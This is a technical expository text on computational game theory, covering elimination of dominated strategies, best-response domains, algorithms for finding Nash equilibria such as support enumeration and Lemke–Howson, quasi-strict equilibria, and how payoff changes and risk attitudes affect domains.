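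Knuth and colleagues let a row dominate another if it pays *at least* as much in every column, so two equal rows dominate each other. They state that the final game is still unique, apart from the order of its rows and columns, which is true of zero-sum games but not of two-player games in general. In a game with a single column and two rows with payoffs (1, 2) and (1, 1), player 1 is indifferent, so either row can be removed, and player 2 is left with either 1 or 2. Their proof shows only that such rows are identical for the player who chooses between them. The counting method works equally well with strict dominance, as Conitzer and Sandholm point out, and then the problem does not arise.

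Knuth and colleagues also prove that elimination is P-complete, which suggests that using many processors at once cannot speed it up dramatically. Their proof builds a game that evaluates a logical circuit, and the removals have to follow the circuit gate by gate. The row for an "and" gate is removed only after two particular columns, and the column for an "or" gate is removed after at least one of two particular rows.

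A rule between dominance by pure strategies and dominance by arbitrary mixtures lets a dominating mixture use at most k rows. Conitzer and Sandholm show that under this rule the order of removal matters even for strict dominance, and that deciding whether a strategy can be eliminated is NP-complete even for k = 3. A removal can take away part of a mixture that we still need. Suppose that k is 2, a mixture of y and z dominates x, and a mixture of v and w dominates y. If we remove y first, we can replace it by v and w, but the mixture that dominates x then uses three rows, one more than the limit. Without a limit, such replacements are always possible.

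### Removing mixed strategies takes at most one more round

The procedure so far removes only pure strategies, but mixed strategies can be removed too. Conitzer and Sandholm note that removing a dominated mixture never helps to remove anything else, because the pure strategies in it remain and any dominance must still hold against them. But a mixture of undominated rows may be dominated, so mixtures can still be removed even when no more pure strategies can be.

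Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, show that it continues for at most one round. A round here removes all strictly dominated strategies of both players at once. They illustrate the result with this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 2.1, 1 | 2.1, 1 | 2.1, 0 |

An even mixture of L and C gives player 2 a payoff of at least 1 against every row, while R gives 0, so the first round removes R and every mixture that uses it. No other pure strategy is ever removed. The result of the second round follows from the joint domain of Up and Middle, which lists the supports of beliefs that make both rows best responses at once.

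| Rows | Domain in the full game | After R falls |
|---|---|---|
| Up | {L}, {R}, {L, C}, {L, R}, {L, C, R} | {L}, {L, C} |
| Middle | {C}, {R}, {L, C}, {C, R}, {L, C, R} | {C}, {L, C} |
| Down | {L, C}, {L, C, R} | {L, C} |
| Up and Middle jointly | {R}, {L, C, R} | empty |

Up and Middle yield the same payoff only if L and C are equally likely. If each has probability a, both rows yield 4 − 4a, which is at least Down's payoff of 2.1 when a is at most 0.475. R must then have a probability of at least 0.05, so both supports in the joint domain contain R. Once R is removed, a is 1/2, and Up and Middle yield only 2. The second round therefore removes every mixture that uses both Up and Middle. For example, moving a probability of 0.1 from each of them to Down raises player 1's payoff by 0.02 whether player 2 chooses L or C. Nothing is removed after the second round.

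Domains also give a short argument for the bound in finite two-player games. A mixture survives a round exactly when the joint domain of its rows contains a support of columns that survived the previous round. The test therefore depends only on the surviving pure strategies, which Echenique and Friedenberg prove under the name *grandfather dominance*. If the last pure strategy is removed in round M, the test uses the same pure strategies in round M + 1 and every later round, so no mixture is removed after round M + 1. Their theorem covers games with any number of players and with infinite strategy sets, provided that the sets are compact and the payoffs continuous.

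They also describe a consequence for observing real players. A researcher who sees someone choose Up can't tell whether the person chose it outright or drew it from a mixture of Up and Middle, which is dominated in the second round. If mixtures could lag far behind pure strategies, such observations would reveal little about how many steps of reasoning a player had taken, but the theorem limits the lag to one round.

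### How far elimination gets in random games

Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, study how effective elimination by pure strategies is in random games, where all rankings of a player's actions against a given action of the opponent are equally likely. A game is *dominance-solvable* if elimination leaves each player with a single action. As the players' action sets grow, the probability that a game is dominance-solvable goes to zero, and the number of rounds needed to solve those that are grows rapidly.

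A simple bound shows why large square games are rarely solvable. A given row of an n × n game dominates another with probability 1/2ⁿ, because it must be better in all n columns. There are 2n(n − 1) ordered pairs of rows or columns, so the probability that any row or column is dominated by another is at most 2n(n − 1)/2ⁿ. This bound is 18% for n = 10 and 0.07% for n = 20.

Alon and colleagues prove that the solvable share also tends to zero if only one player's action set grows. With two rows and n columns, the share is exactly 2·C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. To derive this, we order the columns by player 2's payoff in the first row, from best to worst. The kth column survives the first round if it gives player 2 a higher payoff in the second row than all the earlier columns do, which happens with probability 1/k. If K columns survive, one row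 dominates the other on all of them with probability 2/2ᴷ, and otherwise the elimination stops. Averaging over K gives the formula. The share is 75% for two columns, 35% for ten and 11% for a hundred.

Elimination is also most useful in such lopsided games. Of a hundred columns, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, survive the first round on average. Alon and colleagues likewise find that elimination removes a sizable fraction of the actions when one player has many more than the other, even if it rarely solves the game.

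These results concern dominance by pure strategies, which depends only on how each column ranks the rows. Dominance by mixtures also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Against the rivals (3, 0) and (0, 3), either (1, 1) or (2, 2) would rank second in both columns, but an even mixture of the rivals gives 1.5 in each column and so dominates only (1, 1). Allowing mixtures can make a large difference, as it did for the row of zeros in the previous section's 10 × 10 games.

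*Rationalizable strategies in random games* (Pei and Takahashi, 2019) shows how much the number of rationalizable strategies depends on the payoff distribution in random symmetric games, where both players have the same n strategies and the same payoff function. This number is at most the number of strategies that no pure strategy strictly dominates, which is almost always n when n is large. It is at least the number of *point-rationalizable* strategies, which are those that survive if players are always certain of a single opponent strategy, so that only supports of size one count. Each strategy then has one random best response, and the survivors are the strategies that lie on cycles when we move from each strategy to its best response. On average there are about √(πn/2) of them, or about 12 in a game with a hundred strategies.

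Pei and Takahashi prove that each bound is reached by some payoff distributions. If all payoffs are positive and the highest in each column is more than n times the next highest, an even mixture of the rows that are best in some column strictly dominates every other row, because a weight of at least 1/n on the highest payoff in each column is enough. Repeated elimination then leaves only the point-rationalizable strategies. If all payoffs are negative and, of any two losses in a column, one is more than n times the other, a mixture does worse than a row x in any column where its most likely row does worse than x. The mixture can therefore dominate x only if its most likely row dominates x, so elimination by mixtures removes only the strategies that elimination by pure strategies removes.

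## Finding Nash equilibria from domains

Repeated elimination never removes a strategy played in an equilibrium, but it does not determine which of the remaining strategies appear together in one. To test a pair of supports, let T be a set of rows and S a set of columns. The game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly these supports if and only if S is in the joint domain of T and T is in the joint domain of S.

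To prove this, suppose that (p, q) is an equilibrium with supports T and S. Every row in T is a best response to q, which has support S, so S is in the joint domain of T. Likewise, every column in S is a best response to p, so T is in the joint domain of S. Conversely, suppose that every row in T is a best response to some belief q with support S, and every column in S is a best response to some belief p with support T. Then any mixture of the rows in T, including p, is a best response to q. Likewise, q is a best response to p, so (p, q) is an equilibrium.

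This argument lets us look for p and q separately. The condition on q involves only player 1's payoffs, the condition on p involves only player 2's, and the two have nothing in common except the sets T and S. One linear program therefore looks for q. With the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, a payoff u and a threshold ε as unknowns, it maximises ε subject to

- Aₓ·q = u for every row x in T, and Aₓ′·q ≤ u for every other row x′,
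- qⱼ ≥ ε for every column j in S, and qₖ = 0 for every other column k,
- q₁ + … + qₙ = 1.

We solve for p with a second program of the same form, using player 2's payoffs. The supports belong to an equilibrium exactly when both programs have a positive optimum, so if the first does not, we can skip the second. With three players, we cannot separate the problem this way, because each player's payoffs depend on both opponents' strategies.

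The following table gives both players' payoffs in von Stengel's game with three rows and two columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of supports. Both columns are best responses to the same mixture of rows only if its support is {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}.

| Rows T | Joint domain of T | Supports S for which (T, S) is an equilibrium pair |
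|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1}, {1, 2} | {1} |
| {2} | {1, 2} | none |
| {3} | {2}, {1, 2} | none |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| {1, 3} | empty | none |
| {1, 2, 3} | empty | none |

The game therefore has three equilibria. In the first, the players choose row 1 and column 1. In the second, player 1 plays (2/3, 1/3, 0) and player 2 plays (2/3, 1/3). In the third, player 1 plays (0, 3/5, 2/5) and player 2 plays (1/3, 2/3).

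### Support enumeration

Testing every pair (T, S) in this way is known as *support enumeration*. A 10 × 10 game has 1,046,529 pairs, but if the game is nondegenerate, we need to test only those in which T and S have the same size. In a nondegenerate game, q has at most as many best responses as there are columns in its support S. Every row in T is a best response to q, so T is no larger than S. Exchanging the players shows that S is no larger than T.

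An m × n game has C(m + n, m) − 1 pairs of equal-size supports, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For each such pair S and T, the columns in S and the rows *not* in T together make up exactly m strategies. Conversely, any choice of m of the m + n strategies gives such a pair, except the choice of all m rows, which leaves both supports empty. A 10 × 10 game has 184,755 such pairs, and a 3 × 100 game has 176,850. Ickstadt and colleagues note that if one player has a fixed number d of strategies, the number of steps grows only like nᵈ.

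For each pair of supports of equal size, von Stengel's version solves the equations that set the expected payoffs of the strategies in each support equal. It then checks that no probability is negative and no other strategy has a higher payoff. In a degenerate game these equations may have many solutions, so the linear programs with ε are safer.

The threshold ε is easy to leave out. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, use a program that makes every strategy in T and S a best response but, as they point out, lets some of these strategies have probability zero. Consider this game:

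| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Given all four strategies, their program returns row 1 and column 1, because both rows give a payoff of 1 against column 1 and both columns give a payoff of 1 against row 1. But no equilibrium uses all four strategies, because the rows tie only if column 2 has probability zero, so the exact test has an optimum of 0. The difference matters when listing all the equilibrium supports of a degenerate game. It doesn't matter when looking for a single equilibrium, since the program still returns one. Nor does it matter in nondegenerate games, where no strategy in T or S can have probability zero, because one of the two mixtures would then have too many best responses.

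### The dominance graph

Aras and colleagues wanted to avoid testing most of the pairs. They draw the game as a *dominance graph*, in which arrows show which strategies depend on which. In the simplest version, each pure strategy of either player is a point. Arrows lead from each row x to the columns in its relevancy set R(x), and from each column to the rows in its relevancy set. A cycle follows the arrows from row to column to row and back to its start without visiting any other point twice. The shortest cycles consist of one row and one column that point to each other. (Aras and colleagues call these 3-cycles, because they count the starting point twice.)

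Every equilibrium produces a cycle in this graph. If T and S are its supports, each row in T has all of S in its relevancy set and each column in S has all of T, so arrows run in both directions between every row in T and every column in S. If T and S have the same size, alternating between them gives a cycle through exactly these strategies. If one set is larger, an alternating cycle leaves out some of its strategies, and each of those forms a short cycle with a strategy on the long one. The long cycle and the short cycles together are called a *support tree*.

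In the 2 × 2 game above, row 1 and an even mixture of the columns form an equilibrium. Its support tree consists of two short cycles, one for each column, that share row 1. The paper's procedure attaches short cycles only to longer ones. Since this game has only short cycles, the procedure would miss the equilibrium. Allowing trees made only of short cycles corrects this.

To find the equilibria, Aras and colleagues list the sets of strategies that lie on a cycle or form a support tree, and run a feasibility check on each. They also state that every short cycle is an equilibrium, but matching pennies is a counterexample. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. All four pure strategies are best responses to an even mixture, so every relevancy set contains both of the opponent's strategies, and all four pairs of a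 row and a column are cycles. But the game has no pure equilibrium, because in each pair one player gains by switching. As noted earlier, a relevancy set does not show which of the opponent's strategies have to occur together.

The final check would reject these false cycles. A larger problem is that the graph excludes few pairs of supports. Without exact ties in the payoffs, every undominated strategy has a full relevancy set, so every arrow exists and every pair of supports of equal size lies on a cycle. The graph then gives the same list as ordinary support enumeration but takes longer. In a 10 × 10 game with full relevancy sets, 10! × 9! cycles, or about 1.3 trillion, pass through all twenty strategies, and they all represent the same pair of supports. Aras and colleagues therefore wrote their own program, which keeps one cycle for each set of strategies. The first four columns of this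 table give their results for random games, and the last two give the number of equal-sized pairs for comparison.

| Strategies per player (n) | Average number of sets on a cycle | Share of all support pairs | Time in seconds | Equal-sized pairs, n × n | Equal-sized pairs, (n − 1) × (n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 757 | 4% | under 1 | 3,431 | 923 |
| 8 | 3,775 | 5.8% | under 1 | 12,869 | 3,431 |
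| 9 | 11,772 | 4.5% | 5.3 | 48,619 | 12,869 |
| 10 | 48,768 | 4.6% | 9.8 | 184,755 | 48,619 |
| 11 | 252,567 | 6% | 67 | 705,431 | 184,755 |

The filter leaves 4 to 6% of the pairs, but every relevancy set in these games was reportedly full, so the second column should equal the fifth. The reported numbers are about three to four and a half times smaller, possibly because the authors first removed strictly dominated strategies, as the paper assumes throughout, and counted cycles in what was left. The numbers are close to those for games with one strategy fewer per player. If this explanation is right, the saving came from elimination and the restriction to equal sizes, not from the arrows.

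### A graph on sets of strategies

The second version is the graph on sets of strategies from the earlier sections, where an arrow leads from T to S if S is in the domain of every row in T. Unlike the first version, it works for matching pennies. The domain of player 1's Heads consists of {Heads} and {Heads, Tails}. Player 2 wants the sides to differ, so the domain of player 2's Heads consists of {Tails} and {Heads, Tails}. The only two sets that point to each other are the full ones, which are the supports of the game's equilibrium.

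Aras and colleagues conclude that two sets that point to each other are always the supports of an equilibrium. This isn't true either. Keep player 1's payoffs from the game with three rows and two columns and change player 2's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |

Rows 1 and 3 both have the column set {1, 2} in their domains, so {1, 3} points to {1, 2}. Both columns are best responses to an even mixture of rows 1 and 3, so {1, 2} points back to {1, 3}. But no equilibrium has these supports. Rows 1 and 3 tie only at the belief (1/2, 1/2), where row 2 is better, so their joint domain is empty. The set of all three rows and the set of both columns also point to each other without being equilibrium supports.

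| Condition on T and S | Pairs that meet it |
|---|---|
| none | 21 |
| on a common cycle in the graph of relevancy sets | 9 |
| S in the domain of every row in T, and T in the domain of every column in S | 5 |
| S in the joint domain of T, and T in the joint domain of S | 3 |

The three remaining pairs are row 1 with column 1, row 3 with column 2, and rows 2 and 3 with both columns. In general, if we draw an arrow from T to S exactly when S is in the *joint* domain of T, arrows run both ways between two sets if and only if they are the supports of an equilibrium. This follows from the condition at the start of the section. Drawing the corrected graph takes as much work as support enumeration, though, because each arrow now needs its own linear program.

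Separate domains are still useful as a first filter. Once we have listed all the domains in a 10 × 10 game, we can reject many of the 1,046,529 pairs by looking them up. How many we can reject depends on how many arrows exist. Aras and colleagues found 65% of the possible arrows in random games and 10% in the Location Game. If the arrows in the two directions were unrelated, about 42% of the pairs would survive in random games and about 1% in the Location Game.

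For larger games, the paper proposes the small-support compromise described earlier, which includes only sets of at most k rows and l columns. A single row with no small support then points to all the small sets, and a set of rows whose domains share no small support gets similar *artificial* arrows. According to the paper, every equilibrium still has a support tree with exactly its strategies, however large its supports are.

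That statement also fails when a row has small supports but not the right ones. Take k = l = 1, so that each point is a single strategy, and consider this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

Every strategy is a best response to some pure strategy, so the graph has no artificial arrows. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays rows 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 plays columns 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Row 3 is a best response to only one pure strategy, column 3, so its only arrow leads there. Every cycle through row 3 therefore includes column 3, which the equilibrium doesn't use. Adding artificial arrows from every point would restore the guarantee, but the graph would then exclude nothing.

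Aras and colleagues list some drawbacks of their own approach. They write that methods that enumerate solutions of the underlying algebraic problem are usually faster than support enumeration and need less memory. Unless the graph is sparse, the number of cycles grows faster than the number of support pairs. They also knew of no efficient algorithm that lists each set of strategies on a cycle only once. They call their results preliminary and do not compare running times with any other method.

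### Labels and paths

Instead of enumerating supports, one can work with the corners of the best-response regions. Von Stengel labels each belief with the pure best responses to it and the columns it gives probability zero, and labels player 1's mixed strategies in the same way. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have every label, because a missing label would belong to a pure strategy that has positive probability but is not a best response.

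In a nondegenerate game, only corners have enough labels to form an equilibrium, so we can list the corners of both players' regions and look for pairs that together have every label. In an n×n game, the maximum number of candidates then grows like 2.6ⁿ, instead of 4ⁿ when trying supports. For example, if player 1 has a hundred rows and player 2 has two columns, player 1's regions have at most 101 corners in total, but there are 5,050 sets of one or two rows to try as supports.

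Degenerate games may have infinitely many equilibria, but every equilibrium is a weighted average of *extremal* ones, which are pairs of corners. Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025) prove this in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, even when the players' mixed strategies must satisfy further linear constraints. They use the result for games whose payoff matrices have low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic rows. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for replacing such a game with a smaller one that has constraints.

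The algorithm of Lemke and Howson (1964) finds one equilibrium without listing all the corners. It starts from an artificial point where every probability is zero, which has all the labels, and drops one label. If we drop the label of row 2 in the first game of this section, the path is as follows.

1. Player 1 plays row 2, and column 2 becomes the best response.
2. Player 2 plays column 2, and row 3 becomes the best response.
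3. Player 1 shifts probability from row 2 to row 3 until column 1 is as good as column 2, at (0, 3/5, 2/5).
4. Player 2 shifts probability from column 2 to column 1 until row 2 is as good as row 3, at (1/3, 2/3).

Row 2 is now a best response, so its label is back and the path has reached an equilibrium. At each step exactly one label is a duplicate, and dropping it determines the next step. In a nondegenerate game the path therefore never revisits a point, and it must end at an equilibrium. The same argument shows that the number of equilibria is odd, because the equilibria and the artificial point are the ends of such paths and every path has two ends.

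### Small supports first

Porter and colleagues tested whether a simple search could compete with this algorithm. Their search tries pairs of supports until it finds an equilibrium, starting with pairs of equal size, from smallest to largest, so it looks for pure equilibria first. The order comes from work by McLennan and Berg, who showed that in one type of random game an equilibrium is more likely to exist on small supports than on large ones, and never exists on supports of different sizes.

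The search uses *conditional dominance* to avoid solving a linear program for every pair. A row is conditionally dominated given a set of columns S if some other row gives a higher payoff in every column of S, so neither S nor any subset of S is in its domain. The test only compares payoffs, but it does not detect dominance by mixtures, so it would miss Broker A in the betting game.

After choosing a set of rows T, the search removes the columns that are conditionally dominated given T. If any row in T is conditionally dominated given the remaining columns, it drops T. Otherwise it tries sets S of the remaining columns, repeating the row check with each S before solving a linear program. The domain of a column that is conditionally dominated given T does not contain T, so every pair of supports ruled out by these checks would also fail the test with full domains.

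The test works best when T is small. If T has two rows, a column is dominated if another column gives a higher payoff in both. In a random game with 300 columns, an average of only 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3, remain, by the argument in the previous section for random games with two rows. The number of pairs of columns to try falls from 44,850 to about 19 on average.

Porter and colleagues compared their search with the Lemke–Howson algorithm on games with 300 strategies per player, using 100 games from each of 24 classes and a limit of 30 minutes per game. The search had the lower median time in every class. Averaged over the games that each method solved, it was often 10 to 100 times faster. It solved far more games in several classes and fewer only in the Location Game, where the difference was six games. With uniformly random payoffs, it solved every game they tried, up to 1,000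 strategies per player, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

The search does well partly because many of the test games have pure equilibria, which it finds immediately. In a random game with n strategies per player, each cell is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so there is one on average, and for large n about 63% of the games have at least one. The paper reports that pure equilibria are also common in most of the other classes. It adds that the two programs used different linear algebra software, but that this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

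Both methods did poorly when the players' interests conflicted. At a correlation of −0.9 between the two players' payoffs, neither solved any game in the time allowed. Such games have fewer equilibria, and these tend to use about half of each player's strategies, a size for which there are more possible supports than for any other. As the correlation fell, the search became slow between about 0 and −0.3, and Lemke–Howson became slow sooner, at correlations about 0.3 higher.

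Later work has improved path-following algorithms. *An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008) found that the number of steps on uniformly random games grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of strategies, and that a heuristic reduces this to linear growth. Gatti, Patrini and colleagues report in *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games* that the combination largely outperforms earlier algorithms.

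Savani and von Stengel constructed square games on which Lemke–Howson takes exponentially many steps. Each game has a single equilibrium, which uses every strategy, so one test of the full supports would find it. They therefore extended the construction to games with different numbers of rows and columns, which are also hard for support enumeration. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) gives a simpler version. Finding one equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that have a solution because a path with one known end must have another. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems, and there may be none.

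### Equilibria that use every best response

In the equilibria so far, every strategy in T is a best response to q, but strategies outside T may also be best responses. An equilibrium is *quasi-strict*, a notion Harsanyi introduced in 1973, if T is the complete set of best responses to q and S is the complete set of best responses to p. In the 2 × 2 game above, row 1 and column 1 form an equilibrium that is not quasi-strict, because row 2 is also a best response to column 1. Row 1 and an even mixture of the columns form a quasi-strict equilibrium. In a nondegenerate game every equilibrium is quasi-strict, because q cannot have more best responses than T has members.

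To test T and S for a quasi-strict equilibrium, we only change one constraint in each linear program. Every row outside T must yield at most u − ε rather than u, and the program for the columns changes in the same way. The optimum is then positive only if T is the complete set of best responses to some belief with support S. Hansen and Nie use a program of this form to pick a belief from the interior of a face.

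Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but the complexity of finding one remained open until Hansen and Nie (2026) showed that the problem is PPAD-complete. The hard part was showing that the problem is in PPAD. It is PPAD-hard because every quasi-strict equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard.

Their proof works with the best-response regions and their faces. All beliefs in the interior of a face have the same support and the same best responses. On a larger face that contains it, the support can only grow and the set of best responses can only shrink. Hansen and Nie pick one belief in the interior of each face and assign it two points, the even mixture of its support and the even mixture of its best responses. They extend both assignments linearly to the beliefs in between. Brouwer's theorem, which states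 that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged, then gives a pair of mixed strategies at which the two assignments agree for both players.

Each of these two mixed strategies is a weighted average of picked beliefs from a chain of nested faces. The picked belief from the largest face in player 1's chain and the one from the smallest face in player 2's chain form a quasi-strict equilibrium. Among player 1's strategies, the largest support in player 1's chain must equal the largest set of best responses in player 2's chain, and these sets belong to the two beliefs in the equilibrium. Among player 2's strategies, the smallest sets match in the same way. The paper credits the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra with a correction to this last step.

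There can be exponentially many faces, so an efficient method cannot list them all. Hansen and Nie find the faces around a given point one at a time and use linear programming to compute the picked belief for each face only when they need it. They also replace one step of the map to make the whole map piecewise linear, because fixed-point problems of that kind are known to be in PPAD.

With three or more players, a quasi-strict equilibrium may not exist. Deciding whether such a game has one is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for zero-sum games.

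## What happens to a domain when payoffs change

Payoffs in applied games are usually estimates, and even exact sums of money do not show how much a player minds a loss. Some payoff changes leave every domain unchanged, while others add or remove supports.

### Changes that leave every domain alone

Suppose the bettor receives an extra 10 whenever horse 2 wins, whatever the bet. Every row's expected payoff rises by 10q₂, so no comparison between rows changes. Adding a constant to a column therefore does not change any region P(x) or any domain, and neither does multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number.

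Multiplying a single column by a positive number can move the regions but does not change the domains. Suppose we multiply each column j by some cⱼ > 0. For a belief q, let q′ be the belief with weights qⱼ/cⱼ, divided by their sum S. The factors cⱼ cancel, so row i's expected payoff against q′ in the new game is its expected payoff against q in the old game, divided by S. Since S is the same for every row, x is a best response to q′ in the new game exactly when it is a best response to q in the old game. The beliefs q and q′ have the same support, so D(x) does not change.

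If we double every payoff when horse 1 wins, Bet 1 pays (2, −1, −1) and beats Pass when q₁ exceeds 1/3 instead of 1/2. The corner of the middle triangle at (1/2, 1/2, 0) moves to (1/3, 2/3, 0), but its support is still {1, 2}.

The same rescaled belief works for every row, so joint domains also stay the same, and so do the supports of all equilibria. In von Stengel's game with three rows and two columns, doubling player 1's payoffs in column 2 changes player 2's two equilibrium mixtures from (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) to (4/5, 1/5) and (1/2, 1/2). Player 1's mixtures don't change. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) proves that this reciprocal rescaling also works for approximate and correlated equilibria. With several opponents, the factor for each combination of their strategies has to be a product of one factor per opponent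 for this to work. Other positive factors still preserve the pure equilibria, according to *Decomposition of games* (2019).

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers all rules that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff. The function can differ between cells. Such a rule preserves a player's best responses, and so the best-response regions, in every game if and only if it multiplies all of that player's payoffs by one positive number and adds a constant to each column. The constant can differ between columns.

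A particular game may allow more payoff changes that leave every region in place. In the betting game, we can double the stake on horse 2 without moving any region, because two bets never have a positive expected payoff at the same belief. Norde and Voorneveld (2019), in *Feasible best-response correspondences and quadratic scoring rules*, describe all the matrices that have the same regions as a given one. Each is a positively weighted sum of finitely many fixed matrices, plus a matrix with identical rows. In each fixed matrix, every row is a best response at all the beliefs where it is one in the given matrix, and possibly at others.

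### Supports that survive small errors

A support S in D(x) is *robust* if x is the only best response to some belief with support S. To test this, we also add ε to the payoff comparisons in LP2(S, N∖S) from Aras and colleagues, so that they become Aₓ′·q + ε ≤ Aₓ·q for every row x′ other than x. The support S is robust exactly when the optimum is positive. Unlike LP2, this program is always feasible, because ε can be negative.

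Since ε mixes probabilities with payoffs, its size does not show how large an error the support can survive. For that, let v(S) be the largest lead that x can have over its closest rival at any belief confined to S, which is the optimum of LP1 on the columns of S. If v(S) is positive, S is robust even if the belief with the largest lead leaves out some columns of S, because shifting a little probability to those columns keeps the lead positive. Changing each payoff by at most η changes a lead by at most 2η. There are three cases:

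- If v(S) is positive, S is in the domain and stays there as long as no payoff is off by v(S)/2 or more.
- If v(S) is negative, S is missing and stays missing as long as no payoff is off by |v(S)|/2 or more.
- If v(S) is zero, S may or may not be in the domain. Charging any fee for x, however small, excludes S, and paying any bonus for x includes it.

| Support | v(S) for Pass | v(S) for Broker B |
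|---|---|---|
| {1} | −1 | −0.5 |
| {2} | −1 | −1.5 |
| {3} | −1 | −1.7 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | −0.1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | −0.6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2/7 | 0 |

If passing costs 0.1, every payoff for Pass falls by 0.1. The three pairs drop out of Pass's domain, leaving only {1, 2, 3}. Broker B's domain gains {1, 2, 3}, because at the belief (0.46, 0.44, 0.1), Broker B yields −0.06, Bet 1 yields −0.08, Pass yields −0.1, and the other strategies yield less.

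If S is robust, the same small shift of probability shows that every set of columns containing S is robust too. So if all members of a domain are robust, the domain contains every support that includes one of them. In a nondegenerate game, every member of every domain is robust. To see why, suppose that S is in D(x) but not robust, so that v(S) = 0. By the duality between LP1 and dominating mixtures, some mixture of the other rows gives at least as high a payoff as x in every column of S. The two payoffs must be equal in each of these columns, because x is a best response to a belief that is positive on all of S. The rows in the mixture are then best responses to every belief in P(x) confined to S.

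At least one corner of P(x) is such a belief, because S is a union of corner supports. Suppose this corner has b best responses. The proof that such a corner has at most b columns in its support used b linear conditions, b − 1 of which require the other best responses to earn the same payoff as x. Here one of those b − 1 conditions follows from the others, so the support has at most b − 1 columns. The corner therefore has more best responses than columns in its support, so the game is degenerate.

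In a nondegenerate game, we can therefore describe a domain by listing only its minimal supports. Every column in such a game is also in at least half of the supports of each nonempty domain, because adding the column to each support that lacks it gives a distinct member of the domain. So a counterexample to Frankl's conjecture would have to come from a degenerate game.

### Attitudes to risk

Errors shift payoffs up or down, whereas an attitude to risk bends the whole scale. Suppose that a table lists amounts of money:

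| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the top, middle and bottom rows pay (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4) in money. For a player who maximises expected money, an even mixture of the top and bottom rows gives 2 in each column and strictly dominates the middle row. If the player's utility is instead the square root of the money, the rows become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and all three yield 1 at the belief (1/2, 1/2). The middle row's domain now consists of the support {1, 2}, though this support is not robust. It is robust if utility is the cube root of the money, because the outer rows then yield only about 0.79 at (1/2, 1/2), while the middle row still yields 1.

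Concave functions such as these roots represent risk aversion, because each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last. Making a player more risk-averse means applying an increasing concave function f to the existing utilities, and this never removes a support from any domain. To prove it, suppose that S is missing from D(x) after the change. Then some mixture weakly dominates x on S in the new payoffs, so its average new payoff is at least f of x's old payoff in every column of S, and greater in some column. Because f is concave, f of the mixture's average old payoff is at least its average new payoff, and so satisfies the same inequalities. Since f is increasing, the mixture also weakly dominated x on S in the old payoffs, so S was already missing.

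Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, proves that the set of rationalizable strategies never shrinks under concave transformations of the payoffs and never grows under convex ones. In a finite two-player game, the concave case follows because the domains grow, and a self-supporting pair of sets remains self-supporting when the domains are larger.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, independently proved a similar result that also covers infinitely many actions and states. They call an action justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief, which in a finite game means that its domain is not empty. In their example, two risky actions each pay 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and a safe action pays 1/3 in both. If utility is the θth root of money, the safe action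 is justifiable when θ is at least log₂ 3 (about 1.58). *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the principle to sequences of actions.

The regions of risky rows can shrink even though their domains do not. In the table of money, the top row is a best response when q₁ is at least 1/2 with square-root utility, but only when q₁ is at least 0.63 with cube-root utility. Its region never becomes empty, because the row is always best for a player certain of column 1. *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines one action as safer than another if the set of beliefs at which a player prefers it grows as the player becomes more risk averse. This relation is not transitive in general, but it ranks all actions when the states and actions have a natural order, with higher actions better in higher states.

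When payoffs change, joint domains can lose supports, so equilibria can disappear. With square-root payoffs, the top and bottom rows are both best responses to the opponent's mix (1/2, 1/2). With cube-root payoffs, the middle row is a better response to that mix, and the joint domain of the top and bottom rows is empty.

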